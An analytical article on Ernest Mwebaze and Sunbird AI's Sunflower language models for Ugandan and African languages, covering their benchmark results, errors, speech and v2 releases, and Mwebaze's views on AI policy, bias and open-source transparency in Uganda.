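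The test has other weaknesses. Sunbird designed it, and 100 sentences per language are too few for small differences to mean much. Each sentence has only one human translation to compare with, so a model can lose points for a valid alternative wording or spelling. Specialised translation software may still be better for some languages. NLLB, an older translation model from Meta, scored 0.753 from English into Kinyarwanda, against 0.546 for Sunflower 32B.

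### Knowledge and errors

Sunflower was much weaker on general knowledge. Akera and colleagues tested it with AfriMMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, history and mathematics, in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. Sunflower 32B averaged 41.7% and GPT-4o averaged 64.8%, while guessing would give about 25%. Sunbird's training evidently helped, since the original Qwen 3 32B scored 28.2%. Sunflower did no better when the questions were in English (40.1%), so understanding the language was probably not its main problem.

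The team ranks Sunflower 32B first among the open models in its main comparison. But a longer list of results includes Google's open Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 43.1%. Sunflower scored higher than Gemma only in Luganda.

Volunteers who speak many of the languages also tried the models, some in person and others through an online campaign to find bad translations. They found that Sunflower generally didn't understand slang and often got single words wrong. Even after the preference training, it still invented facts and tried to answer questions about things that don't exist.

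The model also sometimes replied in the wrong language. When asked a question in Jopadhola, for which it had little training text, it could answer in Acholi, a related language for which it had more. Similarities between related languages help a model learn them together, but also make them easier to confuse.

These errors matter most in the uses officials had in mind. In the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, permanent secretary Aminah Zawedde describes a mother in Mbarara asking health questions in Runyankole and getting accurate answers. But Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B* warns against relying on the model alone for medical, legal or financial decisions and recommends that a person check sensitive translations.

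### The conference and Mwebaze's part

Sunbird released Sunflower on 10 October 2025, the day of the AI for African Languages Conference in Kampala. Mwebaze spoke there as Sunbird's executive director, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Sunbird AI Launches a Multilingual AI Model to Bridge Language Gaps*. The ministry says Zawedde officially unveiled Sunflower on 11 October. Either there was a separate event that day or the ministry got the date wrong.

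Mwebaze, Bainomugisha and Quinn co-edited the *Proceedings of the AI for African Languages Conference 2025*, which PMLR published in 2026. The volume has one invited paper, on Sunflower, and six contributed papers. All three also co-wrote the Sunflower paper, so its publication there is weak evidence that outsiders found the results convincing. Mwebaze was also the last author of a contributed paper on how much recorded speech it takes to build speech recognition for Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu.

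Mwebaze's part in Sunflower is unclear. He directs the organisation that built it and is listed second to last among the paper's 14 authors. Benjamin Akera is listed first, which in this field usually means he did most of the work. Quinn is last, which often indicates a senior researcher who guided it. Akera and colleagues don't say who did what, so it would be a mistake to describe Sunflower as Mwebaze's own model.

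### Speech and wider coverage in 2026

Many Ugandans use their languages mainly in speech, and Sunbird next built a model that responds directly to spoken instructions. Sunflower-Speech converts sound into the internal representation that Sunflower 32B uses for words, whereas the usual approach is to transcribe the recording and pass the text to a language model. Sunflower-Speech covers English and nine African languages. Akera is again the first author of the accompanying 2026 paper, and Mwebaze is the sixth of seven authors.

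The main benefit is speed. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Speech*, the model typically starts responding after 55 milliseconds, while the two-step approach takes over a second. Translation quality is nearly the same, with an average BLEU score of 21.6 against 22.0 for the two-step approach. Both fall short of the 24.8 that Sunflower gets from a perfect transcript, so speech recognition errors still lower the score.

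Sunflower-Speech is much worse at transcribing speech word for word than Whisper, the speech recognition model its audio component is based on. In Luganda it typically gets 16.7% of words wrong, compared with 5.0% for Whisper. It sometimes paraphrases the speaker or answers them instead of transcribing. At full precision it needs a chip with about 80 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic or school would probably have to use it over the internet.

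In May 2026 Sunbird updated the 14B model with another round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Sunbird says this made the model more fluent and more reliable on facts. But the translation scores Sunbird gives for the update are the same as those from October 2025, so they don't show how much changed.

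Sunbird later announced Sunflower v2, a set of five speech and text models that extends coverage from 31 languages to 67 across Africa. The main text model has 9 billion parameters and is still a preview. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* lists a score for each language. Over the original 31, the scores average 0.406 for translation into English and 0.369 for translation from English, close to the 14B model's 0.419 and 0.366.

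The comparison is rough because the newer model has a different starting point and the test sentences may differ. Some languages scored lower, including Ateso, which fell from 0.43 to 0.38. Still, a smaller model that covers twice as many languages does about as well overall. This weakens the case for limiting a model to one region, but not the case for having local people collect the text and check the results.

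Another of the new models is small enough to run without an internet connection, which would suit rural schools and clinics, but it is less accurate than the 9B model. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* reports scores, averaged over both directions, of 0.47 in Luganda and 0.23 in Ateso, compared with 0.56 and 0.38 for the 9B model. Sunbird has also built an offline Android tutor on the same Google model that lets children ask science questions aloud in Luganda. Sunbird AI's *Sunbird Tutor · Gemma 4 E2B* describes the tutor as an entry for a 2026 competition, so it is closer to a prototype than an established classroom tool.

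It's unclear whether Sunflower still translates better than the leading general models. Google and OpenAI have replaced the models in the October 2025 test, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old by then. Sunbird runs a public leaderboard, but the translation scores it published with the May update and the two preview models don't include competitors' models. When it announced v2, Sunbird said that its speech recognition outperforms Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude, but this more recent comparison doesn't cover translation.

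Evidence of use is also limited. Sunbird AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed about 3,700 monthly downloads of the 14B model in June 2026 and about 870 in August. These figures may not reflect interest accurately, because developers often download a model repeatedly and one copy can serve many people. Sunbird also offers the models through its online service, where the 9B version is now the default. It says Sunflower is helping Wikimedia volunteers produce material in Runyankole.

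## Public views on AI policy, bias and openness

Most of Mwebaze's stated views on AI come from interviews, press quotations and summaries of talks, so they often include little supporting argument. The fullest source is his undated interview with The Africa I Know. His more recent appearances add little on policy. PC Tech Magazine reported that when Sunbird launched Sunflower in October 2025, he spoke about language as a barrier to information. His ICML talk in July 2026 was about social challenges in Africa. None of the sources consulted, including those from 2025 and 2026, contains remarks by him on catastrophic or long-term risk from AI.

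### Success on real problems

The earliest of these positions dates from 2014, when Mwebaze submitted ten propositions with his thesis. The fourth was that success on real problems "should be a significant way of validating the algorithms". In the first three, he defended the technical work, stating that divergences suit data that form distributions, that predicting the effect of an intervention depends on knowing the causes behind the data, and that under specific assumptions researchers can infer causes from observation alone. Most of the others are quotations or jokes, including a paraphrase of Marcus Aurelius warning against staying close to "the prototype of the majority".

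The propositions come without supporting arguments, but Mwebaze supplied some later. In the undated abstract for *End-to-End African Language Technology*, a lecture for Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he observed that researchers usually collect data, build a model and publish a paper, but that making a system that works in an application is much harder. He promised to discuss the "hacks and workarounds" it takes. He also told The Africa I Know that the right tool for a client may be a simple one that runs on basic machines.

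The cassava app supports Mwebaze's position, because farmers who tried it found a serious fault that the iCassava contest couldn't have revealed. However, success in the field depends on much besides the algorithm. A network failure, for example, reduces uploads however good the classifier is. Mwebaze said that the hardest hurdle of his career had been convincing people that an AI system would benefit them, and that he had wrongly expected organisations to understand AI fairly well. Adoption can also depend on donor funding, so a poor algorithm may spread while a good one goes unused. Benchmarks also let researchers compare two methods on identical data, which is rarely possible in the field. Few people would dispute that real use should count, but Mwebaze's position leaves open the difficult question of how much it should count when it conflicts with a benchmark.

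### Evidence for policy

"Policy is the only way we can create sustainable change in AI," Mwebaze says in the undated Daily Monitor article *Startup in Artificial Intelligence seeks to integrate nature with tech*. When Sunbird signed its five-year agreement with the ICT ministry in January 2023, he said its work included "aiding policy by providing evidence", according to Sunbird AI. Nile Post's *Govt enters deal to leverage artificial intelligence to support country's innovation agenda* (2023) reports a similar remark.

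Mwebaze told The Africa I Know that lasting social benefit comes from policies based on evidence, by which he means data. He said that some of the most useful data, such as social media posts in many languages, changes quickly and is hard for people to analyse, but AI can extract the main points. If the evidence stays robust over time, it can lead to new policy. He gave the Daily Monitor the example of using sensors and algorithms to map noise levels, which officials can use to decide whether a place would suit a school or hospital.

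"The only way" seems too strong, even for Sunbird. Mwebaze says much of its work is building translation and speech tools for start-ups and charities, and these tools can help people without any change in policy.

An analysis of social media also covers only people who post. The Uganda Internet Governance Forum's *Uganda Internet Governance Report* (2025) includes a finding from digital skills programmes that over 90% of women in northern Uganda had no smartphone. This figure may not be representative, since it doesn't appear to come from a national survey. But if it is roughly right, a health ministry that relied on social media would learn little about these women, however many posts it analysed.

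The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that governments will act on the evidence AI produces. *Ministry of ICT and National Guidance to leverage AI*, the ministry's announcement of the 2023 agreement, mentions Sunbird's work for the energy and health ministries but doesn't identify a policy that resulted. The mini-grid project is probably the closest example, although choosing sites is a planning decision within an existing policy.

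### Policy for the local context

Mwebaze also told the Daily Monitor that "we do not want to import policies from our Western partners" and that Uganda should build policy for its own context. Sunbird gave a reason in its January 2023 announcement, saying that imported technology and technology policy may fit local needs poorly and that the communities they would affect had no ownership of them. According to Nile Post, permanent secretary Aminah Zawedde used almost the same words at the signing, though only about technology. It's unclear who wrote the words, so the argument is better treated as a shared position than as Mwebaze's own.

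He has said little about what such a policy should contain. His closest known comments are in a summary of a video interview in Digital Science's *TL;DR Shorts*, published on 19 March 2024. According to the summary, he sees a trade-off between using AI responsibly and stifling the people who develop it, and suggests writing regulations in consultation with communities and involving developers and users throughout. These suggestions are mainly about who should help write the rules.

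Consultation takes time, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly. Julian Rweju, a director at Uganda's National Information Technology Authority, argued that a policy can be obsolete by the time it takes effect, as Nalubwama (2026) reported in *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year*. Her agency is therefore encouraging sectors to write their own rules, as the Bank of Uganda has already done for finance.

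Uganda still appeared to have no national AI strategy in early December 2026. The ICT ministry had expected to finish one by June, according to Uganda Online's *Uganda's AI Strategy Set for June Launch Amid New China Partnership* (2026). On 1 October, Nalubwama reported that the government would launch it before the end of the year. Three weeks later, the ministry launched a separate data strategy, and allAfrica still described the AI strategy as upcoming.

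Mwebaze has no documented role in the strategy. The 2023 agreement made Sunbird an adviser to the ministry's innovation hub, so officials may have consulted him. But the ministry's account of its consultations, *Ministry Engages Stakeholders on Uganda's National Emerging Technologies Strategy*, doesn't mention him.

The drafting process only partly fits what he asked for. The ministry held discussions with people from farming, health, finance and other sectors. An undated opinion piece in The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, had earlier complained that there was no draft policy or public update a year after the ministry launched its AI taskforce. The ministry also plans to align the strategy with recommendations from UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Katusiime (2026), in *AI@70*, reports that in June Uganda and UNESCO validated an assessment of the country's readiness for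 AI. The ministry hired the firm of Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi, to help with the drafting, according to NTV Kenya's *Uganda taps Kenyan firm to shape national AI roadmap*.

All of this may fit with Mwebaze's objection to importing policies from the West, because a government can adapt international principles without copying another country's law. A small country also has good reason to use shared standards, since the largest AI companies operate across borders and are unlikely to redesign their products for Uganda alone.

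A more serious problem is that locally written policy can also harm people. Rweju said that the government wants to use national ID numbers to track what each citizen looks for on its online services, so that it can tailor those services. At the 2024 Uganda Internet Governance Forum, a panel on journalism heard that people in power use collected data to target and threaten individuals. An international privacy standard might protect a Ugandan journalist better than rules her own government wrote. The consultation Mwebaze proposes would help only if it included government critics and if officials took their objections seriously.

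Internet Society's *Uganda Internet Governance Forum (UIGF)* (2024) lists Mwebaze on a panel about human rights and AI governance at the forum, alongside the head of legal at the privacy group Unwanted Witness.

### Two kinds of bias

Mwebaze told The Africa I Know that bias works in two ways. AI systems can overlook communities that are missing from the training data, which he called a huge risk for Africans. Systems that have learned a bias can then spread it when people use them.

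These problems can occur separately. A speech recogniser trained without any Lugbara will recognise it poorly. But if a bank's staff have unfairly refused loans to women for years, a program trained on their decisions may have plenty of data about women and still refuse them too often.

His first remedy is representative data, which he cited as one reason for Sunbird's language work. This is a good answer to the first problem, and Sunflower's large lead over Gemini in Lugbara suggests that local data can make a substantial difference. Representative data would help the women in the loan example much less, because more records of unfair decisions would teach the program the same pattern.

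Data that includes a language may still not represent many of its speakers. Some of the Bible translations in Sunflower's data use archaic language that few people would use to ask about a sick child. A single translation score for a language also can't show whether the model translates an elderly farmer's words as accurately as a student's.

Better representation also requires people to give up data. The Observer piece warned that Africa could become a "data colony" that supplies personal data and buys back finished AI products at high prices. It also called for datasets in Ugandan languages, annotated by Ugandans, which is close to what Sunbird produces. But because Sunbird shares its work openly, foreign companies can use it too. This may well benefit Acholi and Ateso speakers by improving the companies' models in those languages, but it does little to keep the profits in Uganda.

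The second remedy is public education. Mwebaze argues that people who understand what AI does with their data can demand fair representation and sound policy. Comments at the 2024 forum give this some local support. Speakers said Uganda's 2019 data protection law requires organisations to explain their privacy notices before collecting data, but that low awareness and small budgets were still a problem. But education alone leaves much of the work to the people with the least power. A woman who knows a bank's program is biased still needs a regulator or court that can make the bank fix it.

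Mwebaze's third remedy is to involve users in building a system, which he admitted is "easy to say but quite hard to do in practice". The team behind the cassava app heard farmers' criticism only after it had built a version for them to try. Involving farmers earlier might have changed what the team set out to build.

### Open code and opaque decisions

The interviewer also asked Mwebaze how AI systems that nobody can interpret could guide decisions affecting whole communities. He replied that this is "where things get a bit complicated". All of Sunbird's systems are open source, so people with the technical knowledge can audit and build on them. Sunbird also tries to give clients at least a fair understanding of what a system does. He added that the right approach depends on the use, since choosing sites for mini-grids is quite different from making health predictions.

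Publishing a model lets people inspect it but doesn't explain its decisions. An official who gets a strange answer from Sunflower 14B can download the model, ask the question again, change a word and see whether the answer changes. But she can't find the reason for the answer by reading the model's parameters, which are about 14 billion numbers, or the code, which combines them in the same way for right and wrong answers.

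The prototype-based cassava classifier from Mwebaze's doctoral research was much easier to explain. When it used Euclidean distance, a researcher could list how much each colour contributed to the distance between a leaf and each prototype, which would show why the program chose one diagnosis over the other. Publishing the program would therefore have explained most of how it worked.

Openness still has advantages for large models. Outsiders can check Sunbird's claims without its permission, for example by testing Sunflower on sentences from a district or age group that the original test missed. They can also keep using the version they tested, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers. Researchers who want to trace an answer to activity inside a model need access to its weights.

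His answer works best for mini-grids, which he described as an optimisation problem that accounts for educational and agricultural needs. If the software ranks sites by explicit criteria, an official can check how much weight it gives to a school or a farming area, change the weights and see which villages move up. Any part that uses a neural network, such as one that finds buildings in satellite images, would still be harder to explain.

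Openness works less well where few people can carry out an audit. Mwebaze said that Africa has too few people with AI skills and that their expertise is often limited. He didn't give an example of an outside audit of a Sunbird system. Users can also understand in general how a system works without knowing why it reached a particular decision about them.

One possible reply draws on his 2014 proposition. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Perhaps a model that has worked well on real problems deserves similar trust. This argument is fairly convincing for something like a disease map, where officials care mostly about the overall pattern, but much less so for a patient or loan applicant whose case the model gets wrong.

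That person needs a way to challenge the result. Christopher Kantinti, an official at Uganda's national ID authority, argued that AI decisions affecting individuals should be open to correction, Nalubwama reported. Uganda's data protection law already includes safeguards on automated decisions, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Open code could help an expert support an appeal, but the applicant would first need to know which information about her led to the refusal.
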